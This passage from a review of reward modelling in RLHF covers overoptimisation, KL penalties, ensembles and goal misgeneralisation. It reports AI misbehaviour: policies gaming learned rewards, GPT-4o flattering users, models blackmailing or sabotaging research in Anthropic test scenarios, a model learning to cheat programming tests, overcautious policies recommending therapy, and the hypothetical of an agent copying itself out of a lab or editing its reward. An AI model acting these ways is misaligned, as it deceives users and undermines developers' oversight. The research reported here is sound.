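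Other methods add information about which differences should not affect the score. In *reWordBench* (2025), training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase the same score made it more robust to paraphrases and also to quite different changes in the input. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that adding a measure of semantic alignment to the training objective improved performance on Chat-Hard by over 4% for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

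A simpler idea is to penalise scores that do not balance around zero. Labels fix only the difference between two scores, so 102 and 101 fit a label as well as 0.5 and −0.5 do. A zero-sum penalty adds the square of the two scores' sum to the training loss, which favours the second pair. A batch-wise version requires only that the scores in each training batch add up to about zero, which discourages extreme scores without requiring each pair to balance. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, reports tests of the pairwise version at several strengths, but its developers left the penalty out of their default training.

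### Users who want different answers to the same question

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to different preferences. Its benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers to the same question, which differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. In a set about armed robbery, a short, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Because the best answer changes with the prompt, a reward model can't succeed by always favouring one style.

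Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, some of them language models prompted to act as judges. The table shows a selection. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% on choosing the best of four.

| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% |
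| Tulu 3, explicit, 8 billion | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3, implicit, 8 billion | 55.4% | 31.1% |

Even the best models chose the wrong answer about half the time, and much larger models did no better than Skywork, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters. The larger models were also far less consistent. Across three wordings of the same prompt, Skywork kept all four answers in the same order in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3 and 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

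The two Tulu models share an underlying language model, so the 7-point difference on pairs supports Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models carry over better. The explicit model also ranked answers more consistently.

More labels seem to have helped only a little. Skywork's second reward model, for which the company collected tens of millions of comparisons, scored 68.0% on pairs when built on Llama 3.1, compared with 64.7% for its predecessor built on the same language model.

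The benchmark counts ties as errors, so the models that scored below 50% on pairs didn't necessarily favour unsuitable answers. The lowest score, 30.0%, came from a language model that had to rate each answer separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and such ratings often tie.

RMGAP tests whether a reward model can work out from the prompt what a user wants, so it doesn't cover raters whose preferences are unstated. If users send identical prompts but half want a formal definition and half want a chatty one, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can satisfy at most half of them. The benchmark is also largely synthetic, since language models wrote the answers and the tailored prompts, though Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the data by hand. They left open whether higher scores on the benchmark would lead to better policies.

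### Reversed rankings and broader labels

A reward model whose accuracy drops from 75% to 65% is weaker but still picks the better of two answers more often than chance. Below 50%, it does worse than chance, and optimising against it is likely to make the policy worse on that kind of task. The clearest example of accuracy falling below 50% is Razin and colleagues' result with paraphrases, which affected only implicit reward models in a very simple experiment.

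Explicit reward models have also preferred the worse answer more often than not on realistic tests. Lin and colleagues trained one with 2 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a collection of ordinary users' choices between chatbots. It scored 35.9% on Chat-Hard and 37.7% on RewardBench's safety comparisons. A plausible reason for the low safety score is that users usually prefer an answer to a refusal, whereas safety tests often reward the refusal.

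More labels corrected only one of these weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues increased the training data for their ordinary 2-billion-parameter model from 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons, its safety score rose from 59.9% to 73.8%. Its Chat-Hard score rose only from 37.3% to 38.0%, and the text penalty took it no higher than 42.1%. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama 3 and trained on a different large dataset, scored 65.1% on Chat-Hard. Not all reward models therefore show the reversal on Chat-Hard, but ten times as many labels did not remove it from the 2-billion-parameter model.

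The content of the labels often mattered more than their number. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the same base model scored 74.1% on safety after training on Anthropic's dataset, which includes comparisons about harmlessness, and 52.4% after training on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave the higher reasoning score, 83.0% against 70.3%.

In Le and colleagues' harmlessness results, models trained on a smaller dataset did better on a larger dataset's test than models trained on the larger dataset itself. The larger one, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 26,874 training comparisons between safer and less safe answers. The smaller one, RAIL, has only 7,862, but its labels cover several criteria for responsible AI. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test, the strong Llama model was 96.5% accurate after training on RAIL's correct labels and 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF's. Qwen scored 95.3% and 88.1%. On RAIL's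 test, the models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored only about 81%, compared with 91% to 92% for those trained on RAIL. RAIL's broader criteria may explain these results, although the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

Broad data has limits too. The 15 million forum votes described earlier helped reward models detect planted errors but not predict subjective preferences. Testing a reward model on a different dataset also can't reveal a mistake that most raters share, such as favouring work that only looks finished.

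## Whether fresh labels and limits on optimisation close the gap

A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar outputs does harm only if a policy produces them. Some researchers therefore hold that a reward model doesn't need to be accurate on every possible output. Developers can keep the policy's outputs close to those that raters have labelled, and collect new labels as the outputs change.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed having raters label the policy's behaviour while it trains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the practitioner Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model, but treats it as manageable.

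### Labelling what the policy does now

Leike and colleagues reproduce a result in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent on an Atari game. The learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. Raters had stopped labelling, so nobody could mark down the loopholes the agent found.

Anthropic's researchers tried the remedy on language models in 2022, in the project with crowdworkers described earlier. They repeated three steps:

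1. Train the best policy they could with the current reward model, and collect crowdworkers' choices between its replies.
2. Add these choices to the earlier ones and train a new reward model on all of them.
3. Train a new policy on the new reward model, then return to the first step.

The researchers updated the models about once a week for five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

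A controlled test separated the effect of fresh labels from the effect of having more labels. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original language model. A second learned from the same number of comparisons, with a third from the original model, a third from best-of-N sampling and the rest from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

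Fresh labels did not fully close the gap. Crowdworkers still rated the later policies lower than the reward models predicted, and the researchers attributed much of the shortfall to the change in the policy's outputs. Labelling also became harder as the policy improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the original model's replies, but only 67% of those between replies from the trained policies. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, even 50 rounds of new labels did not produce good policies.

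The same project showed that new labels can miss the behaviour developers want. To make the model harmless, the researchers had crowdworkers provoke it and choose the more harmful of two replies. Some policies then overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The labelled data contained many bad replies but few thoughtful refusals, so it gave the policy little guidance once it had learned to refuse. The researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead.

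### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can't label everything a policy produces, so they need a way to choose what to label. Leike and colleagues suggest using the reward model's uncertainty, but they distinguish between two sources of it. The model may be uncertain because raters would disagree, or because it has too little data to predict what they would choose. More labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

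Comparing several reward models can separate the two. Suppose two models both predict a 50% chance that a rater would choose answer A over answer B. A label on that pair doesn't help developers choose between the models, because both made the same prediction. On another pair, one model predicts a 95% chance that a rater picks A and the other predicts 5%. The average prediction is again 50%, but a single label multiplies the odds in favour of one model by 19.

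Developers can also search deliberately for the reward model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues propose training agents to find outputs that the reward model overrates, then having people review those outputs and add them to the labelled data. They warn that this might require more labels than anyone can afford.

Choosing which examples to label by how much the reward models disagree can't find a mistake that all the models make with confidence. A system that chose examples this way failed to catch the robot hand's behaviour described earlier.

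### How far a penalty should let the policy move

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the existing labels are still informative. To test how strong the penalty needs to be, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies on an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last, and had raters compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

Optimisation improved the summaries when the penalty was strong. As the researchers relaxed the penalty, the reward model predicted further gains, but raters' preference for the summaries peaked and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with raters' preferences. The "pls halp" summaries came from a policy in this over-optimised range.

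The researchers also used best-of-N to optimise ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models, so a better reward allowed more optimisation. A penalty and a better reward model can therefore complement each other, since the better model makes a weaker penalty safe.

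Davis, who took the optimistic side in the exchange about biased ratings, cited the rise and fall of raters' preference as evidence that the KL penalty matters in practice. Wentworth replied that the test also relied on people's ratings, so the penalty that produced the outputs raters liked best could still be too weak for the goal.

Another contributor to that exchange pointed out that a KL penalty discourages outputs that were unlikely under the starting policy, whether or not they are harmful. For instance, if the starting policy gives a flattering falsehood 20% of the time, training it to do so every time produces a KL divergence of only 1.6. If it gives an excellent answer one time in a million, training it to give that answer every time produces a divergence of 13.8. The penalty would therefore discourage the excellent answer much more than the flattery. Under Aouad and colleagues'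 law, a fixed limit on KL divergence also caps the achievable gain, however many labels developers collect.

In *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course, Lambert describes how developers have set the strength of the penalty. The first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL divergence and adjusted the penalty's coefficient to move the measured value towards it. If the target was 10 and the measured value was 15, the coefficient rose by 2%. Later developers mostly returned to a small fixed coefficient.

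The KL penalty in Anthropic's 2022 experiments had a coefficient of 0.001 and made almost no difference. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the average score. Little of the benefit of fresh labels in those experiments therefore came from the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a penalty to limit optimisation. Developers often omit it when a program checks the answers because they see less risk of overoptimisation, and Lambert agrees. The lecture gives several examples from systems that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have none. In TMax, a recipe that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final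 version left it out. These choices are weak evidence about learned rewards, which remain easier to exploit than program checks.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Developers can also limit optimisation by stopping it early, but they need a way to tell when. Anthropic's researchers split their labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and scored its outputs with the other. The two scores were close at first, but the second then fell below the first, which suggested that the policy was exploiting quirks of the first model. The researchers cautioned that the two models might share some failures, which this test would miss.

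In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a stopping rule with a guarantee. They first measured how often the problem occurs in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They made proxy rewards by blending a true reward with another random reward, then optimised policies against them with increasing strength. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

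Their explanation is geometric. They represent a policy as a point, given by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All possible policies lie within a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two reward functions disagree.

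Suppose the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards is 30 degrees. Moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to slide along it. If it slides at less than 60 degrees to the proxy's direction, it stays within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. If it slides at 70 degrees, the proxy reward still rises, but the policy might be moving at 100 degrees to the true reward's direction, which would lower the true reward. Developers who know that the rewards differ by at most 30 degrees can therefore stop once raising the proxy reward further would require moving at more than 60 degrees to its direction.

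In the experiments, this kind of stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. The rule has to prevent drops under every true reward within the permitted angle, including many under which further optimisation would have been harmless. It also requires a limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, which accuracy on held-out labels doesn't provide.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

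Instead of stopping the policy, developers can lower the scores of outputs that the reward model may be overrating. The usual method is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately and used together. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, compares three ways to combine their scores:

- Use the average score.
- Use the lowest score, which is called worst-case optimisation.
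- Subtract a penalty from the average in proportion to the variance, which measures how much the models disagree.

Suppose five reward models score a bad answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and all score a better answer 3. The bad answer wins on average, by 3.4 to 3, but loses by 2 to 3 under worst-case scoring, which uses each answer's lowest score. It also loses if 0.1 times the variance of an answer's scores is subtracted from their average, because its variance of 7.84 reduces its score to about 2.6.

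Like Maxwell's cautious system, worst-case scoring works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the output. But it can also reject a good answer because one model underrates it, and the paper acknowledges that this caution can reduce performance.

Ensembles also require a lot of computation, since each member may be a large language model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that they need extra memory and computing power even when developers train only a small add-on for each member. It seeks an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both and that developers could add to any reward model they have already trained.

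Pessimistic scoring helps most when the reward models make different mistakes. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment, averaging five reward models worked because the models seldom overrated the same square. But models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. Leike and colleagues note that common neural networks extrapolate linearly far beyond their training data, so their scores can become enormous on extreme inputs.

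Suppose, for example, that five reward models have all learned to reward the spinning robot arm for joint speed, at between 0.08 and 0.12 points per unit. At a speed of 200, they give the arm between 16 and 24 points for speed alone. If a successful attempt is worth 5, spinning scores higher even under worst-case scoring. The models' scores for spinning do vary, but the penalty on that variance would have to be nearly 20 times the one in the previous example to reverse the ranking.

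More labels can make shared mistakes harder to detect. If raters predictably add 2 points to work that looks finished, each reward model will learn that bonus more precisely as labels accumulate. The models' scores will converge, and an uncertainty penalty based on their disagreement will shrink towards zero even though the error remains.

### Where new labels help most

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that helps to explain why fresh labels can be worth more than additional old ones. It limits the difference between how well a policy appears to do, as measured with the reward model on a sample of prompts, and how well it does under the true reward. Both measures include a KL penalty. The bound adds three terms:

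difference ≤ sampling error + reward-shift error + clipping error

Sampling error comes from testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and answers. It halves when the number of prompts quadruples, if the number of answers per prompt stays the same. Adding answers without adding prompts helps less, because extra answers to one prompt provide no information about other prompts.

Clipping error comes from a shortcut in the KL penalty, so more data does not reduce it. If training makes an answer a million times more likely, the penalty for that answer should be 13.8 times the penalty's coefficient. To keep training stable, developers often cap the number that they multiply by the coefficient. With a cap of 5, the penalty for that answer is much too small.

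Reward-shift error is the term that depends on labels:

reward-shift error ≤ C × (typical error of the reward model on the training distribution)

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. C measures how far the policy has moved from the labelled examples. It is calculated by dividing each prompt-answer pair's probability under the policy by its probability under the training distribution, squaring these ratios, averaging them over the training distribution and taking the square root. C is 1 when the two distributions are the same.

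For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error is 0.05. The policy now gives only one style of answer, which made up 1% of the labelled examples. C is then 10, and the bound on the reward-shift error is 0.5. If developers collect new labels until half of the labelled examples come from the current policy, C falls to about 1.4. The bound falls to 0.07 if the reward model's typical error stays the same.

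Developers would have to cut the typical error to a seventh of its size to get the same bound without changing where the labels come from. If the average squared error were inversely proportional to the number of labels, this would take about 50 times as many labels.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for changed prompts and a factor for changed answers. If each factor is 3, C could be as high as 9. Labels on the current policy's answers reduce only the factor for changed answers. If users start asking about new topics, developers also need labels on those topics.

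C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million chance, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. Its KL divergence is only about 1.1, but C is 100. Choosing the best of seven samples gives about the same KL divergence but a C of only 1.9, because no answer can become more than seven times as likely. A penalty on average KL can therefore still allow the rare, overrated answers that worry critics.

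The bound assumes every answer the policy gives had some chance of appearing among the labelled examples. It also depends on how far the reward model is from the true reward, which developers usually can't measure from comparisons. Tang and colleagues recommend labelling answers close to those the policy now produces, but don't derive a rule for how many labels are needed.

### Fresh labels that reinforce a mistake

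New labels correct a policy only if raters can judge its new outputs. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. More of the same labelling would have made the reward model more consistent in giving high scores to replies with invented addresses.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's own account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and this outweighed the main rewards during training.

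These labels came from ordinary users in real conversations, so they should have reflected how people use the model better than comparisons from hired raters. But they recorded whether users liked a reply, and people can like flattery that is bad for them. Results on standard tests looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release.

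### Harms that come before any label

Iterated labelling corrects a policy's mistakes after the policy has made them. Leike and colleagues point out that some mistakes are too harmful to make even once, such as a robot injuring someone or a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. A reward model has to score these actions correctly before the policy ever takes them.

One proposal is to ask people to judge hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words because realistic videos of events that have never happened may be hard to generate. An agent that plans ahead could then reject a dangerous action without trying it. Another proposal is to learn rules that block some actions completely. Even a large negative score might not stop an agent that expects a larger reward later, whereas a block would. However, people would need to recognise in advance which actions could lead to disaster.

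*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) presents a method meant to make a robot's learned reward work in new situations without more labels. The robot learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. If a person shows it how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, an ordinary reward function might learn only that paintbrushes belong in the bag.

The method uses a language model to work out what the person was trying to do. The model compares the demonstrations with other movements in the same scenes and describes the difference, for instance as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the language model picks out those that serve that purpose and matches them to familiar ones. In this example, it matches modelling clay to a paintbrush and treats a toothbrush as irrelevant. The robot then scores its plans with the original reward function.

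In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method was better than methods based on appearance or wording at predicting which of two movements a simulated person would prefer. It beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a bag and storing objects in a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. A language model that matched objects without first inferring the purpose did worse. On a physical robot arm, the method correctly favoured packing clay with the art supplies and storing a phone with the valuables.

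This supports the optimists' argument that pretraining can supply a concept, so a few examples only have to select it. But the person never states the purpose, and the language model can infer one that is too narrow or too broad. If someone keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot should learn to keep liquids away from electronics, but it might learn only to avoid laptops. The experiments also gave the language model descriptions of the objects, which a robot elsewhere might get wrong. The system doesn't yet recognise when it is unsure of the purpose, and Amin and colleagues propose that later versions ask the user.

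## Whether an agent trained on a correct reward learns the goal behind it

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the labels have produced a reward that is correct in every case that comes up in training. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, the reward can't favour one over the other. The difference appears only when the policy encounters a case where the two goals conflict.

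*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a policy staying competent off distribution while appearing to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. A robot that can still walk in an unfamiliar room but goes to the wrong place can do more damage than one that has lost the skill and falls over. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the policy must be capable of doing the intended task in the new setting. It counts a policy as having a goal if the policy's behaviour fits that goal, whatever is going on inside it.

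Researchers can tell this failure apart from an error in the reward model by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm scored highly because the learned reward was wrong, whereas a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly because the reward is right and the policy has stopped doing what earns it.

### The coin at the end of the level

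The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on many different levels, but always put the coin at the far right, against a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The policy still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

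The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained policy picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.5%, because the coin is often in its path. The small difference may only mean that the trained policy was better at staying alive.

The reward in these experiments was correct. The agent received it for getting the coin and never for reaching the wall. But in training, "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

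Langosco and colleagues designed their levels to produce this result, but Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had designed. An agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting and had the skill to look for a better order. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

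### Two per cent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained policies with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000) greatly improved the policy's behaviour when the coin was moved in testing, and doing it in more levels helped further.

This result supports the optimists' claim that a modest number of well-chosen examples can determine what a policy learns. The other side of the debate can also use it, because the variety of examples mattered more than their number, as with Tyre's examples of happiness. More levels with the coin on the right would not have distinguished between the two goals.

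A little variation in training does not always teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, researchers trained a policy to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The policy kept relying on location until that region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

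Developers also have to know which conditions to vary in the training data. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever the user prefers, and no amount of data from those years would include a lockdown. Every training set holds many such conditions fixed without anyone choosing to.

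*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to search for the missing cases automatically. The method trains the policy on situations where its regret is high, meaning a better policy could have earned much more reward. For example, a policy that only runs right has high regret on a level with the coin behind it. Searching for the lowest reward works less well, because it can select levels where even the best policy would earn little. Both searches can find only situations the developers' software can generate, and the reward has to be right in those situations too.

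### Planning with an estimate of the reward

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains why the problem could get worse in systems that plan. A reward function scores what has already happened, so to choose between plans it hasn't tried, an agent uses a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. Training moves this estimate towards the actual reward only for the kinds of plan the agent has tried, and an inventive agent will come up with plans unlike any of those.

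In RLHF the reward is also learned, so errors can enter when developers fit the reward model to labels and again when the training algorithm fits the value function to the rewards. Perfect labels would remove only the first source of error.

When an agent carries out a plan that it overvalued, the low reward corrects its estimate. In a video game, the agent loses one level by making this mistake. Byrnes points out that the correction would come too late for some plans, such as the agent copying itself out of a laboratory or editing its own reward function.

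Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but their value function scores the plan as bad, and they act on the value function's score. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which in effect edits their reward function to match their values. This is admirable in a person, but a developer relying on the reward function to control an AI system would have reason to worry if the system did the same.

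Langosco and colleagues' experiments include a small test of the first part of this argument. The researchers examined the value function that their training method had learned from CoinRun. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy had learned something different from the value function. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value function's estimates were highest just before the wall. This shows that an estimate can differ from a correct reward, but not that plans follow the estimate, because this policy didn't use the value function to choose its actions.

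Fitting the value function more closely to the reward does not fully solve the problem. Byrnes argues that if the reward contains errors, a closer fit teaches the agent to exploit them, while a looser fit makes what the agent learns depend more on chance and the order of training. An exact fit would therefore be safe only if the reward were correct.

### Having a concept and aiming at it

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth distinguishes two possible results of training an AI system on a trillion examples of happiness. The system could organise some of its thinking around a roughly human concept of happiness, or its planning process could use that concept as its target. Wentworth expected the first to happen, even without labels, but not the second.

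Tyre took the distinction between a system's concept and its aim to be the familiar one between outer and inner alignment. Wentworth disagreed, because outer and inner alignment concern a feedback signal outside the system and an aim inside it, whereas a concept and an aim are both inside the system.

Wentworth expected the planning to aim at high ratings instead, because a system that aims at ratings gets more reward whenever ratings and happiness differ during training. But if the ratings are right in every training case, both aims get the same reward, so the argument is strongest against labels with systematic errors. With correct labels, the outcome depends on which aim the training method favours. According to Wentworth, the researcher Alex Turner hoped it would favour the intended one.

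The same distinction came up in the dispute over Barnett's claim that GPT-4 had nearly solved value specification. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected advanced AI to have trouble predicting human judgements, and that getting values into a system's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise.

Barnett's claim is therefore about the reward and doesn't settle what the agent will aim for, though it may have some bearing on that. Another participant argued that what matters is how simple a goal is for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. If the system has a concept of what people value, adopting it as a goal might take very little extra information. But in CoinRun, the policy learned something easier than getting the coin, even though the coin was plainly visible.

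### What pretrained models do with correct examples

The CoinRun policy was trained from scratch. Optimists think pretrained language models are different because they start with concepts of good and bad behaviour. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga argues that training on values then quickly pushes a model towards good behaviour. Agarriga points out that models usually behave well when told clearly what their developers want, and that their written reasoning is mostly honest, but concedes the main objection, that models may not yet be capable enough for the feared behaviour to appear.

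There is a simple mathematical reason why the starting point matters. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often it uses each one. In their simplified model:

push towards a policy = its share of the mixture × (its average reward − the mixture's average reward)

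Suppose the intended policy has a share of 30%, a shortcut has 20%, and both earn 1 in training. Other policies make up the remaining 50% and earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The push towards each policy is its share times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.15 for the intended policy and 0.10 for the shortcut. A correct reward therefore widens the lead that one of them already had. This helps the developers if pretraining favours the intended policy, but hurts them if it favours the shortcut.

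The researchers then built a language model that would fail in this way. They taught it to answer half the time as "Alice", who gets questions marked A right and refuses those marked B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Next they rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the mark. In another version, the marks were years. After training on 2025 tasks, the model performed poorly on 2026 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Labelling each new year's tasks would therefore not prepare such a model for the following year. Barzdukas and colleagues present these results as proofs that such failures can exist, not as models of how they arise naturally.

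Language models can also make the CoinRun mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in every biased training question was A, and models learned to choose by position instead of by content. This bias carried over to kinds of data the models had not trained on. Further training on unbiased questions reversed it, though unevenly.

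The most informative results on realistic behaviour come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model that sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios designed to tempt it. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

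In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios, bringing the rate to about 1%. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a step in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

This is good evidence for the optimists, since training on advice changed how the model acted in situations that looked quite different. It also qualifies the success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Leike cited. That model had trained on scenarios like those in the test, and it misbehaved much more often in very different situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios. Most of these experiments trained models on example responses instead of rewards, but Kutasov and colleagues report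 similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

A model can also learn to cheat from correct examples because of the reasons behind them. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), which followed a suggestion by Turner, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant cheating. They then trained the model on only the honest solutions, with the instruction removed. It cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in, training on honest solutions reduced cheating.

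The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Unlike CoinRun's levels, the training examples didn't leave the goal ambiguous, because the test problems were no different from the training ones. The set-up is artificial and has only 146 examples, and the same data reduced cheating in two models that already cheated a lot. But the result shows that checking every outcome correctly may not be enough if training also reinforces the model's reasoning.

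*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes widening the training data to cover decisions that matter most in advanced systems, such as whether to evade human control. It also warns that this could backfire if a highly intelligent system came to see the training as a kind of lie.

Developers would benefit from being able to predict which goal a given course of training will produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training had determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were consistent. In about 90% of pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would pick more often. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences from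 its training history with good accuracy.

Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes colour had more influence. A policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A rule about which features a policy will favour may therefore not hold in another set-up.

Many of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another, and they kept some preference for the first object's features even when those features played no part in the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value that feature more and the new one less, and reversing the order of the stages could substantially change their final preferences.
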